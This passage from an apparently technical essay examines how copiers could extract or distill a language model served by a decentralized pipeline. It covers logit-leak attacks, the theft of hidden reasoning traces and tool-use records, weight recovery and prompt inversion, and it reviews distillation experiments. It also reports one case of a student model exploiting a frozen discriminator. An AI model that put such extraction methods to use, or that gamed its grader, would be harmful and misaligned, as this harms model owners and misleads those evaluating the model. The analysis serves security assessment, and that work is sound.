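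After the team told them about the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in ways that made it harder or more expensive. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) reports that OpenAI was by then the only major commercial provider that still gave access to log-probabilities, and only for a few models.

The same paper also shows how a copier could learn more about G. Most language models rescale the activations to a fixed length just before the last layer, so that they all lie on a sphere, and the last layer then stretches the sphere into a many-dimensional ellipse. Fitting that ellipse to the outputs reveals how the layer stretches. Finlayson and colleagues did this for a model with a million weights and h = 64. For larger models the cost rises steeply:

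| Model | Estimated cost of queries |
|---|---|
| babbage-002 | about $1,000 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | over $150,000 |
| a 70-billion-weight model at GPT-4 Turbo prices | over $16 million |

They roughly extrapolate that fitting the ellipse for the largest of these would take thousands of years with their method. Even a perfect fit would leave an orthogonal matrix unknown, and the UPM mainly uses orthogonal matrices for its transforms.

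Other work has tried to recover details of the architecture. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently estimated that h was about 4,096 for gpt-3.5-turbo, with under $1,000 of queries. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) tries to estimate a model's depth and total number of weights as well, from APIs that reveal less. These results matter to companies that keep their designs secret. They matter much less for a UPM, whose architecture and code can be public from the start.

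### Students that match in some ways and not others

A student model can have capability comparable to its teacher's on a task without behaving identically, because the two can make different mistakes. In one experiment by Jagielski and colleagues, a teacher recognized 97.4% of house-number digits correctly. A student trained with only 4,000 of its answers, along with many unlabelled pictures, got 97.1% right. Yet the two disagreed on 2.4% of the test pictures, almost as many as either got wrong.

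Most customers would not care whether they used the teacher or the student. The difference would matter to someone who had tested the teacher carefully for a particular purpose, because the results might not apply to the student. Safety test results might not apply either, since those tests often use unusual inputs, where the outputs of students and teachers tend to differ most.

A student model that matches its teacher's probabilities more closely isn't necessarily better at tasks, so *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-$K$ Censored API Access* (2026) measures capability separately from how well the probabilities match. The paper studies what a copier can learn when an API shows only the most likely tokens. If those tokens add up to 97% of the probability, for example, the copier doesn't know how the other 3% is distributed.

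A student might also match its teacher on only one task, such as the school algebra problems that a company pays for. It would not count as equivalent if equivalence means equal performance on everything, but it would fully replace the teacher for that company. If a protocol earned equal amounts from 100 tasks, one such student would cost it at most 1% of its revenue, but 100 customers who each trained a student for their own task could eliminate all of it. The excludability ratio could stay high while this happened, because nobody would have a model equivalent to the original.

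Finally, a student might do better than its teacher. Jagielski and colleagues define the aim of task accuracy extraction as matching or exceeding the teacher's accuracy. A student that exceeds its teacher can't be functionally equivalent to it, because it answers differently wherever it corrects a mistake. Commercially, it would be worse for the protocol than a perfect copy, since customers would prefer it.

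A student with comparable capability might owe little of it to the teacher, because it can also learn from public data, published weights or other models. Measuring the teacher's contribution requires training the same student without the teacher's answers. Jagielski and colleagues ran this comparison using an image-model teacher trained on a billion private images. A student trained on the teacher's labels for 1.3 million public images had the right answer among its top five guesses 94.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for a student trained on the public labels and 97.2% for the teacher. Access to the teacher therefore added only 0.6 points, and even if a protocol had blocked distillation completely, a competitor could still have trained a student that scored 93.7%.

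## How a model is distilled by a customer and by a participant

Distilling a model means choosing prompts, collecting the teacher's outputs, discarding the bad ones and training the student on the rest. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) took 200,000 prompts from a cleaned-up collection of real chatbot conversations. They saved GPT-5-Chat's answer to each one and trained students of 3 to 14 billion weights on the pairs, with three passes through the data and about 2,400 updates. To find bad outputs, the company in the algebra example could substitute each solution back into its equation.

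The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, notes that a student's capabilities depend partly on how many outputs and how much training compute the copier can get. The training method depends on what the outputs contain. A customer may receive text alone or text with logits, and a participant may see things that no customer sees.

### Training on logits

Take the earlier algebra teacher, which gave "4" a probability of 85% and "−4" 10%, and suppose the other 5% went to "7". Two students both give "4" a probability of 60% but differ on the rest:

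| | "4" | "−4" | "7" | Loss from the text | Loss from the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 85% | 10% | 5% | | |
| Student A | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Student B | 60% | 10% | 30% | 0.51 | 0.21 |

A customer who receives only text sees the token "4", so the loss is −ln 0.6, or 0.51, for both students. A customer who receives the logits can calculate all three probabilities and compare them with the student's, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

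KL(p‖q) = Σ p(k) · ln(p(k) / q(k))

p(k) are the teacher's probabilities and q(k) the student's. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match. Student B's divergence is higher because B treats 7 as a likelier mistake than −4, which nobody could tell from the text.

The two losses also lead to different updates. Training moves each logit in proportion to the gap between the student's probability and the target. When student B trains on the text, the target is 100% for "4" and zero for everything else, so its logit for "−4" falls even though its probability for that answer already matches the teacher's. Training on the teacher's probabilities leaves that logit unchanged and lowers only the one for "7".

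Customers could estimate the probabilities from text by asking the same question many times. If "−4" has a probability of 10%, about 10 in every 100 answers would be "−4". But that takes 100 queries for one token, and longer answers soon diverge, so few of them give information about the same later token.

Many teachers are far more confident than this one, and their wrong answers have probabilities too small to affect the loss. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the example of a handwritten 2 that has a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7. For another 2 it might be the other way round. This reveals which 2s look like 3s, but a student trained on the raw probabilities would barely notice. Their solution was to divide every logit by a temperature T before calculating the probabilities:

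p(k) = exp(z(k)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

With logits of 10, 6 and 1, the probabilities are:

| Temperature | "4" | "−4" | "7" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.01% |
| 4 | 68% | 25% | 7% |

Dividing the teacher's logits by a temperature above 1 keeps the answers in the same order but gives the wrong ones enough probability to affect the loss noticeably. The student's logits are divided by the same temperature during training, and afterwards the student runs at a temperature of 1.

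Developers often combine this with the ordinary loss on the correct token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the combination as

L = (1 − α) · CE(y, q) + α · T² · KL(p_T ‖ q_T),

where CE(y, q) is −ln q(y), the loss on the correct token y, and α sets how much each part counts. The subscript T marks probabilities calculated at temperature T. A higher temperature shrinks the gradients by roughly T², or 16 times at T = 4, and the T² in the formula compensates for this.

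Hinton and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits. A small network trained only on the correct labels made 146 errors on the test images. When it was also trained to match a larger network's probabilities at a temperature of 20, it made 74, close to the larger network's 67. The team then removed every 3 from the small network's training images. It still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after the team raised its built-in tendency to answer "3". It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probability of "3" that the larger network gave to images of other digits. The team used the test set to choose how much to raise that tendency, which makes the result look somewhat better than it is. Still, the result suggests that a model's probabilities can teach a student about inputs that the copier never sent.

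Matching probabilities in this way requires the teacher and student to share a vocabulary. It is harder when the protocol returns only the most likely tokens, because the copier must decide how to handle the missing probability, for example by ignoring it or by treating all the missing tokens as one. Song and Zheng (2026) point out in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that this choice affects which mistakes the training corrects.

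### Training on text

With text alone, the copier trains the student to make the teacher's answers more likely. For a prompt x and an answer with tokens y(1), y(2) and so on, the loss is

L = −Σ ln q(y(t) | x, y(1), …, y(t−1)),

where q is the student's probability for each token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. If the answer is "x = 4" and the student gives its three tokens probabilities of 90%, 80% and 50%, the loss is 0.11 + 0.22 + 0.69 = 1.02. Most of it comes from the "4", so that is where training changes the student most. As *SODA* (2026) explains in setting out this standard method, the sum covers only the answer. The prompt is left out because the student doesn't need to learn to write prompts. The method works for any pair of models, since the student can split the text into its own tokens.

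A student can learn much more from answers that include the teacher's reasoning. Suppose three pens cost $4 and the question is what 21 pens cost. The bare answer, $28, gives the student very little to imitate. If the teacher also writes that 21 pens make 7 groups of three, and that 7 × 4 = 28, the student gets two easy steps to copy. Companies that sell reasoning models usually hide the full reasoning from customers. The Frontier Model Forum considers attempts to extract it among the most urgent forms of hostile distillation. A copier can build a dataset of prompts, answers and reasoning, or ask the teacher to criticize and improve reasoning that the copier supplies.

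A copier can also train the student on records of tool use, which cover longer tasks. A model that fixes a bug might search the code, read an error message, edit a file and run the tests again. The copier saves the whole sequence and trains the student on the model's actions. The error messages and test results come from the tools, so training would normally skip them, as it skips prompts. According to the Frontier Model Forum, copiers who target these skills want to copy how the model completes a whole task as well as its reasoning. If the tools run on the customer's computer, the model's actions are harder to hide than its reasoning because the protocol has to send the actions to the customer.

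### Grades and the student's own mistakes

A student trained only on the teacher's text learns from the situations the teacher got into. If the student makes an arithmetic slip in the second line of a solution, the saved solutions may contain no example of how to recover from it. Song and Zheng cite a theoretical result in which the total error from such mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length, so a task ten times as long could have up to a hundred times the error.

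On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write the answers and the teacher give feedback on them. With logits, the copier can compare the teacher's and student's probabilities at every token the student wrote. The teacher then has to score text it didn't write, which takes a separate query for every token if the protocol only returns logits for newly generated tokens. The feedback also isn't always good. Song and Zheng report that in mathematical reasoning, a teacher becomes less accurate at continuing a student's work as that work gets longer.

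A copier who sees only the teacher's text can use the teacher to grade the student's answers. If the student writes four solutions and the teacher scores them 2, 7, 3 and 9 out of 10, training makes solutions like the second and fourth more likely. A score contains less information than a full answer, but it applies to what the student wrote. The Frontier Model Forum also describes copiers who ask the grader to explain its criteria, which gives them more reasoning to train on. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares a teacher's scores with two alternatives, a list of criteria for each prompt and a second model that learns to judge the answers.

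Chi and colleagues developed a method of the last kind. They trained a judge, called a discriminator, to give the teacher's answers higher scores than the student's. If D(teacher) and D(student) are the scores for two answers to the same prompt, the discriminator's loss is

−ln σ(D(teacher) − D(student)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

With scores of 1.5 and 0.5, σ(1) is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. Training the discriminator widens the gap between the two scores, while training the student raises the student's score. The discriminator has to keep learning along with the student. When Chi and colleagues froze it, the student began to exploit it after about 300 steps by writing answers unlike the teacher's, up to 1,300 tokens long.

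This method can be harder to interrupt than one that uses the teacher as a grader. The discriminator learns from the teacher's saved answers, so the copier needs no further queries after collecting them, and a protocol that cut off access at that point would not stop the copying.

### What each position in a protocol sees

Participants can use these methods too, and they may see more than customers do. Long and colleagues don't describe in detail how a UPM would serve customers, so this table and its discussion are largely inferred from the pipeline design.

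| Position | What it sees | What it could train a student on |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | their own prompts and answers, and logits if the protocol returns them | text, and possibly logits |
| First stage | prompts and generated tokens from many customers | text |
| Middle stage | activations | activations, if it can match them to text |
| Last stage | activations, logits and chosen tokens | logits, if it can match them to prompts |

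The first stage must receive the tokens to turn them into lists of numbers. Each token the model generates must also return there before the model can produce the next one. The owner of a first-stage machine can therefore read whole conversations without paying for queries. Any reasoning tokens that the protocol hides from customers also pass through this machine.

The amount of text could be large. Suppose a protocol processes a billion tokens a day, split equally among 10 copies of each stage. Each first-stage machine would then receive 100 million tokens a day. The 200,000 answers collected by Chi and colleagues were limited to 1,536 tokens each, so they contained at most 307 million tokens, which the machine would receive in about three days. The copier would also learn which prompts people are willing to pay for, which would help anyone planning to compete for the same customers.

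The last stage calculates a logit for every token in the vocabulary, so a participant running it can see the logits even if the protocol returns only text to customers. But that participant may not have the prompt, and training a student requires the text as well as the logits that followed it. They could send their own prompts as a customer and wait for some to reach their machine, or put a second machine in the first stage. They might also try to reconstruct other people's prompts from the activations, an attack that *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (2025) studies. The UPM's changing transforms would probably make this reconstruction harder.

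Getting a place in the last stage is much easier than collecting a whole model. The earlier attacker, who owns 0.1% of the machines in a protocol with 10 copies of each stage, has about a 1% chance of holding a last-stage place at any one assignment, and a 63% chance of having held one after 100 independent assignments. To copy the weights, they would need all 20 stages within three steps. The UPM's rule that machines keep their stage protects the weights, but it also lets an attacker in the last stage stay there and collect logits for as long as they like.

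A protocol could avoid this problem by letting only a few trusted operators run the first and last stages, as Pluralis did for Pluralis-8B. But it would then depend on the kind of central operator that Pluralis wants to do without.

The owner of a middle-stage machine can see the activations that enter and leave its layers. On their own, these add little, since the owner already has the weights that compute the outgoing activations from the incoming ones. They become more useful if the owner also knows the text. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) describes methods such as FitNets, which train the student's internal activations to resemble the teacher's. The student then learns from the teacher's intermediate steps as well as its final answer.

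The UPM makes this harder because every transform changes the activations the student is supposed to match. However, orthogonal transforms preserve the distances and angles between activations. Suppose two tokens have activations (3, 4) and (4, 3), which are about 1.4 apart. A quarter turn changes them to (−4, 3) and (−3, 4), but the distance stays the same. A student trained to reproduce these distances, rather than the activations themselves, might not be affected by the transforms. Relational distillation, another method in the same family, uses such relationships, but Long and colleagues don't test it against the UPM.

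### Customers who run part of the model, and trusted hardware

Some systems give part of the model to the customer. *Petals* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) describes a network in which volunteers' machines each run some of a large model's layers. The customer's computer holds the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers. It sends those lists through the volunteers' machines and then calculates the next-token probabilities itself. For BLOOM, which has 176 billion weights, the customer stores 3.6 billion, about 2%, and the volunteers run all the transformer layers.

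A Petals customer therefore has the logits for every answer, and also has activations from inside the model, because their computer keeps the inputs it sent to each server. This does no harm in Petals because Borzunov and colleagues serve only models that are already public. In an unextractable protocol, the same arrangement would give every customer information that otherwise only certain participants could see.

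A UPM would also not hide the customer's text from the participants. Borzunov and colleagues warn that machines running the first layers can recover the input tokens. A UPM would have to send customers an updated table after every transform or leave the boundaries next to the customer untransformed.

*Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models over Wide-Area Networks* (2026) splits a model between the user's trusted device and a cloud server that the user doesn't trust, to protect the user's privacy. If the user's part includes the last layer, the user also gets better data for distillation, so a protocol that sells access may have to choose between protecting its customers' privacy and protecting its model.

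Trusted hardware could protect both to some extent. It runs a program in a part of the chip that the machine's owner can't read, and it can prove to others which program is running. Borzunov and colleagues suggest it as one possible way to protect users' text. It would change each position differently:

- In the first stage, prompts could arrive encrypted, and the owner would no longer be able to read the conversations.
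- In the middle stages, the owner would lose access to the activations, and also to the stage's weights and the transforms.
- In the last stage, the hardware could choose the token and encrypt it for the customer, keeping the logits hidden.
- The customer would still see the answer, since that is what they are paying for.

Trusted hardware that worked perfectly would leave participants knowing no more than a customer. It would have to cover every machine in the stages it protects, because one ordinary machine in the last stage could still record logits. In a system like Petals, the customer would need trusted hardware too. Requiring it would exclude many of the consumer machines that these protocols are meant to use.

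### What an open training recipe gives a copier

Companies that sell access to private models often keep the architecture, data and training methods secret as well as the weights. Long and colleagues point out that with a UPM, only the weights need to be secret. Long argued in 2024 that an open training process matters more for understanding a model's behaviour than access to its weights, because people can check that nobody has poisoned it. But this openness also helps anyone trying to copy the model.

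The published vocabulary lets the copier build a student that uses the same tokens and match logits directly. If a private model split text differently, they might have to train on its text alone. The published architecture lets them give the student the same layers, so any stage they have obtained will fit into it. If the code fixes the random starting weights, the student can start from those too, although in the image experiments by Jagielski and colleagues this brought students only slightly closer to their teacher.

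The training data may help a copier the most. Hinton and colleagues found that the teacher's original training set works well for teaching the student. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) treats lacking this data as an obstacle for copiers. In its scenario, a developer publishes a model in a locked form meant to make it hard to adapt. An attacker who has all the locked weights, but not the text the developer used, tries to distill the locked model into an ordinary one. The paper therefore compares distilling one locked model, Qwen3-0.6B, on the developer's own text with distilling it on two versions of C4, a public collection of web text. In a protocol with open data, the copier would already have the training data.

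A protocol could try to keep its training data secret, but that would be difficult because first-stage machines have to process the text. Prompts are hard to hide for the same reason. Long and colleagues accept that participants can use outside the protocol anything they have unprotected access to, including code and data.

Openness also affects what a copier can gain from distillation. A private model's answers might reflect unusual data or training methods that competitors don't know about. With an open protocol, competitors can already read the training recipe and mostly lack the compute to follow it. Distillation is attractive to them only if it reaches the same capability with less compute than following the recipe.

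### Combining partial weights with outputs

One kind of extraction combines a model's outputs with some of its weights. Long called it "a more complex variant of the model distillation problem." An attacker could keep the stages they have, initialize the missing ones with random weights, and train only those until the whole model imitates the original. Long and colleagues discuss a similar attack on a protocol without transforms.

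Two tests outside decentralized training give some idea of how well it might work. *Taylor Unswift* (2024) proposes releasing language models with some of the weights converted into a form that people can run but supposedly can't turn back into the originals. It tests whether distillation can restore those weights by replacing the protected ones in Llama-3-8B's feed-forward layers with random numbers and training them on the original model's probabilities. On WikiText-2, a standard test text, the retrained model had a perplexity of about 257, compared with 12.7 for the original.

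The distillation attempt clearly failed, but a longer or better training run might have achieved more, and the team had an interest in its own method proving secure. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (2025) later broke the scheme by recovering the protected weights directly from what the scheme releases, at a computing cost of $0.01 to $0.22 per model. The failed distillation had therefore given little indication of how secure the weights were.

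*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) had more success with partial weights, in small image-recognition networks. The researchers recovered weights by measuring a device's power consumption while it ran the network. With larger networks, they could recover only the first layers accurately. They kept those layers and retrained the rest from new starting weights. In all three architectures tested, having more of the original layers substantially reduced the training data needed.

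The image experiments kept a run of complete layers from the start of the network, while *Taylor Unswift* removed weights from inside the layers. A participant in a protocol would hold complete stages, which is closer to the image experiments. But those networks were small, and it's unclear whether the saving would be similar for a large language model.

The UPM's transforms would not necessarily prevent this. An attacker who keeps one stage, or several from the same time, and trains everything after them has no mismatch to repair, because the new layers learn to use the activations in whatever form they arrive. This is especially simple with the first stage, since its input is ordinary tokens. But one stage may be only a twentieth of the model, so the attacker would still have to train most of it.

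An attacker could also use activations to replace a missing stage. The attack in *Locking Pretrained Weights* first trains each new part of the model to reproduce the outputs of the corresponding locked part, then trains the whole model on logits. A participant with one machine before a missing stage and another after it would see that stage's inputs and outputs, which the first phase requires. The two machines also receive the transforms at those boundaries, so the participant could convert activations from different times into a common form.

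Finally, logits could help an attacker who has every stage, but from different times. In a model with 20 stages and 2,048 numbers per token, the attacker lacks 19 bridge matrices of 4.2 million numbers each, or about 80 million in total. The logits for one token provide at most 2,048 independent numbers, because the last layer calculates them all from 2,048 numbers. Judging only by this count, the logits for about 39,000 tokens could contain enough information to determine the bridges, while training such a model takes billions of tokens. But the equations are nonlinear, so the attacker would have to search for a solution by training, which might need far more data or not work at all.

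No published experiment on a UPM seems to have tested the combined attack that Long described in 2024. When Long and colleagues retrained mismatched stages, they used ordinary web text instead of the model's own outputs, so they measured how useful the stolen weights are without distillation.

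## How much capability a student acquires

Experiments can test the second premise of the case against withholding, that a model's outputs carry enough information to train a comparable one. A useful experiment needs three scores on the same test: the teacher's, the student's after distillation, and the student's before it. Suppose a student scores 70% and its teacher 80%. That looks like a near copy, but if the student already scored 68% before it trained on any of the teacher's answers, the teacher added very little. The share of the gap that distillation closed is

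(student after − student before) / (teacher − student before),

which here is 2/12, or about 17%. A negative share means that distillation made the student worse.

### Copying ChatGPT in 2023

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) reported pessimistic results from an early test in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) to imitate ChatGPT, using up to 150 million tokens. They collected ChatGPT's answers from public sources, including about 50,000 conversations that users had posted on a sharing site.

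At first the copying seemed to work. About 70 crowd workers compared answers to 255 prompts without knowing which model wrote which, and they rated roughly 70% of the students' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. The students did much worse on tests with fixed answers. These are their scores on Natural Questions, which asks for facts about things covered in Wikipedia:

| Student | Before | After broad imitation | After imitation on similar questions | ChatGPT |
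|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 | 31 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 | 31 |

Broad imitation lowered both scores and didn't improve coding or general knowledge, no matter how much data the team added. The students had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA did the same 13% of the time before training and 81% of the time after training on 150 million tokens. A second answer from ChatGPT also used a list 83% of the time. The crowd workers were not experts, and many seem to have mistaken confident, well-organized answers for correct ones.

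Imitation worked better when the training questions resembled the test. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 question-and-answer pairs in the test's style, and the 13B student trained on them closed 64% of the gap. It may not have learned many new facts, since 6,000 invented pairs are unlikely to contain the answers to most of the test. It probably learned to give short factual answers, and so made better use of what it had already absorbed in pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text. The researchers think fine-tuning (further training on a small, specific dataset) generally works this way, and concluded that matching ChatGPT broadly from a weaker starting model would take a dataset closer in size to the one used in pretraining. However, they tried only fairly simple ways of collecting data.

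### Training on written-out reasoning

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek presented R1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report, the company also fine-tuned six open models from the Qwen and Llama families on 800,000 samples. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the model, lists the Qwen students' scores on two mathematics tests. One is the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, and the other is a set of 500 contest problems. The last row gives R1's own scores, as Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) report them in *s1*:

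| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B student | 28.9% | 83.9% |
| 7B student | 55.5% | 92.8% |
| 14B student | 69.7% | 93.9% |
| 32B student | 72.6% | 94.3% |
| R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% |

The largest of these students came within about 7 points of its teacher on the harder test. Others then trained the students further by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers and needs no teacher. The survey lists Skywork-OR1-32B-Preview, built this way from the 32B student, at 79.7% on AIME 2024, level with R1. A copier can therefore use distillation to get close to the teacher's score and other training to match it.

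Muennighoff and colleagues tested how few examples a student needs. They collected 59,029 questions, along with the reasoning and answer that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking gave to each, and chose 1,000, favouring varied questions that two smaller models could not solve. After training on these, their student, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, went from solving 8 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024 to solving 15. It solved 17 when the team made it reason for longer by preventing it from stopping and adding the word "Wait". Gemini solved 18. With only 30 problems, the differences between 15, 17 and 18 could be due to chance. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 doctoral-level science questions, the student rose from 49.0% to 56.6%.

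An automated grader judged only about 54% of the 1,000 saved solutions correct. The student improved anyway, which suggests it learned how to work through problems more than it learned the particular solutions. Training on all 59,000 examples added little, while training on 1,000 randomly chosen examples gave much worse AIME results. So a protocol that limits each customer to a few thousand queries may not prevent much of this kind of copying.

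Results from three groups show roughly how the amount of training data affects students with 32 billion weights when R1 is the teacher. The student in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) trained on 920 examples and scored 61.2% on AIME 2024. Bespoke-32B, which Muennighoff and colleagues include in their comparison, trained on 17,000 and scored 63.3%. DeepSeek's own student trained on 800,000 and scored 72.6%. The groups selected data and ran the test differently, but the first thousand examples clearly raised scores far more than the next several hundred thousand.

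The written-out reasoning seems to explain why these results differ from those of 2023. *The Distillation Game* (2026) directly compares training with and without it, using newer commercial teachers and a small student, Llama-3.2-3B. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the student scored 0.8% before this training, 3.4% after training on questions and final answers alone, and between 51.8% and 54.8% after training on reasoning from Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 mini. The initial score is so low that the student probably failed to give answers in the form the test expected, so part of the gain may come from learning that form. On the harder MATH test the gain from reasoning was much smaller, from 11.3% with answers alone to between 12.1% and 16.3%. A student of 3 billion weights apparently couldn't learn much from reasoning about harder problems, even from strong teachers.

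### What the student could already do

Qwen2.5-32B, the base model for DeepSeek's 32B student, scored 16.8% on AIME 2024 in the tests in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, so distillation from R1 added about 56 points. DeepSeek also trained the same base model by reinforcement learning alone, and that model scored 47.0% according to the survey. More than half of the gain was therefore available without a teacher.

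The 920-example study compared its student with three models that other groups had trained from the same base by reinforcement learning:

| Model | Examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B base | none | 16.8% | 8.3% | 34.9% |
| SimpleRL-32B | 8,000 | 27.3% | 10.2% | 48.4% |
| DAPO-32B | 17,000 | 50.6% | 32.9% | 48.7% |
| ORZ-32B | 57,000 | 41.9% | 33.3% | 57.7% |
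| Distilled from R1 | 920 | 61.2% | 50.0% | 60.0% |

The teacher's examples beat the best of the others by 10 to 17 points in mathematics, but by only about 2 points in science. In mathematics, too, the base model already had much of the ability but used it unreliably. Given eight tries per problem, it found the right answer at least once on 46.9% of the AIME 2024 set. Training on 920 examples was enough to teach it to reason at length and more consistently.

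Some of the capability a student seems to gain from its teacher may also come from how people run the student. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) examines the finding that s1 improves when it spends more tokens on reasoning. It reports that models show this pattern whether or not they were distilled, mainly because cutting their reasoning short makes them perform worse.

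All of DeepSeek's students had the same teacher and training data, so the rise from 28.9% to 72.6% in the earlier table must come from differences among the students. They differed in size and also in pretraining, since the two smallest started from versions of Qwen specialized in mathematics. Likewise, Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023 that starting from a larger model helped more than adding imitation data.

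The quality of the available open models therefore matters as much to a copier as access to the teacher. Today, someone copying a protocol's model could start from a strong open base model. If the protocol's model were well ahead of every open base, the copier would be closer to the position of Gudibande and colleagues, whose student models lacked most of their teacher's abilities.

### Student size, data and the teacher's quality

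Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, avoided the problem of borrowed pretraining by training their students from scratch. Their models had between 143 million and 12.6 billion weights, and the longest training runs used 512 billion tokens. The students trained on the teacher's probabilities for every token of ordinary web text. The team then fitted a formula for the student's loss, L(S), on text it had not trained on:

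L(S) = L(T) + g · (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

L(T) is the teacher's loss, N the number of weights in the student and D the number of tokens it trained on. A, B, α, β and γ are positive constants that the team estimated from the experiments. The last bracket shrinks as the student gets bigger or trains for longer, so a student with unlimited size and data would match its teacher exactly. The factor g is

g = L(T)^(−c) · (1 + (L(T) / (d · L(0)))^(1/f))^(−kf),

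where c, d, f and k are further positive constants and L(0) is the loss that the same student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. A lower teacher loss makes g larger.

A better teacher therefore lowers the first term of the formula, because the student has a better target, but raises the second, because the target is harder to imitate. With invented numbers, a teacher with a loss of 2.4 might leave its student 0.10 behind, at 2.50. A stronger teacher with a loss of 2.2 might leave the same student 0.35 behind, at 2.55, which is worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap. It suggests that someone making a very small student shouldn't always use the best available teacher.

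The formula fits the measurements to within about 1%. It implies that a teacher's size and training affect the student only through the teacher's loss, so a small teacher trained for a long time is as useful as a large one with the same loss. Some students reached a lower loss than their teachers.

Students distilled from a teacher did better than students trained directly on the text when the number of tokens was modest. With enough tokens, direct training caught up and then did better, because a student that imitates a flawed teacher is held back by the teacher's errors. Larger students need more tokens before direct training overtakes distillation.

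These results apply only partly to a protocol's customers. Busbridge and colleagues gave every student complete probabilities for billions of tokens. A customer who receives only text doesn't have these probabilities, though a participant in the last stage could collect them, as the previous section described. They also measured loss instead of performance on tasks, and their law doesn't directly cover a student that starts from a strong published base, as the reasoning models above did.

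Task results also show that a larger teacher isn't always better. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) reports that a specialist teacher with 8 billion weights taught a student of the same size better than a teacher with 14 billion. It also shows that teacher and student need not be related. A Qwen3-8B student that learned from Intern-S1-mini, a science model from another developer, went from 19.3 to 31.3 on the target task. But when heavy specialization had made the teacher worse at everything else, the student got worse at everything else too. In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026), most students improved, but on some tasks at least one ended up worse than it started.

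### Skills and facts

A test score can rise because a student has learned new facts or because it has become better at combining facts it already had. Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, separated the two with an artificial task. Each "fact" was a table of random entries that turned two digits into a third, so a model could only know an entry by memorizing it. The skill was to apply several tables in the right order. In a chain, each step uses the result of the step before. In a tree, the model has to work out two branches separately, remember the first result and then combine them:

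- Chain: ((a ∘ b) ∘ c) ∘ d
- Tree: (a ∘ b) ∘ (c ∘ d)

The students began with 20 tables and could do chains but not trees. One teacher knew five more tables, and another could do trees. The team used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes answers and is trained to match the teacher's probabilities for each token. Averaged over four models, students of the teacher that could do trees solved 79% of trees with shapes they had never trained on, compared with under 1% for a control group. Students of the teacher with extra tables correctly answered 13% of single questions about those tables and about half a percent of chains made from them.

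The result was similar with real questions and a Qwen3-4B student. One teacher had trained on 809 questions about events and facts from 2026 and answered 84.6% of them correctly. After distillation with the same questions as prompts, the student's accuracy fell from 11.3% to 9.6%. Another teacher scored 43.8% on 201 math contest problems. After distillation on 799 other problems, the student's score rose from 17.4% to 23.9%, which closed about a quarter of the gap with the teacher.

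The failure with facts came largely from the training objective. The usual version of on-policy distillation changes each token's score roughly in proportion to the probability the student already gives it, so if the student gives the right answer almost no probability, training hardly changes its score. Tang and Yang switched to an objective that weights tokens by the teacher's probabilities. Accuracy on the new tables then rose from 11% to 54% for Qwen3-4B and from 33% to 94% for Gemma-2-2B.

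A copier can extract facts through a model's outputs, but only the facts it asks about. Learning one entry in a random table doesn't help a student predict the next, whereas a student that has learned to solve trees can solve new ones. Ordinary training on a teacher's text directly raises the probability of whatever the teacher wrote, so it should teach facts better than the usual on-policy method, but the copier would still need text that covers each fact. This need for coverage may be part of why broad imitation failed in 2023, when the students' data covered only a tiny fraction of what ChatGPT could recall.

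Tang and Yang mention another reason to be cautious about gains in skill. They cite research that matched the gains from on-policy distillation without a teacher, by suppressing tokens that the student itself gave a low probability.

### Long tasks with a teacher that gives only text

Contest problems have short answers that are easy to check, but people increasingly pay for models that carry out long tasks, such as fixing a program. *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested distillation on such tasks. The teacher, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, gave only text. The student, Qwen3.5-4B, could write to the teacher for advice while it worked, and the team saved the successful attempts in which it had done so.

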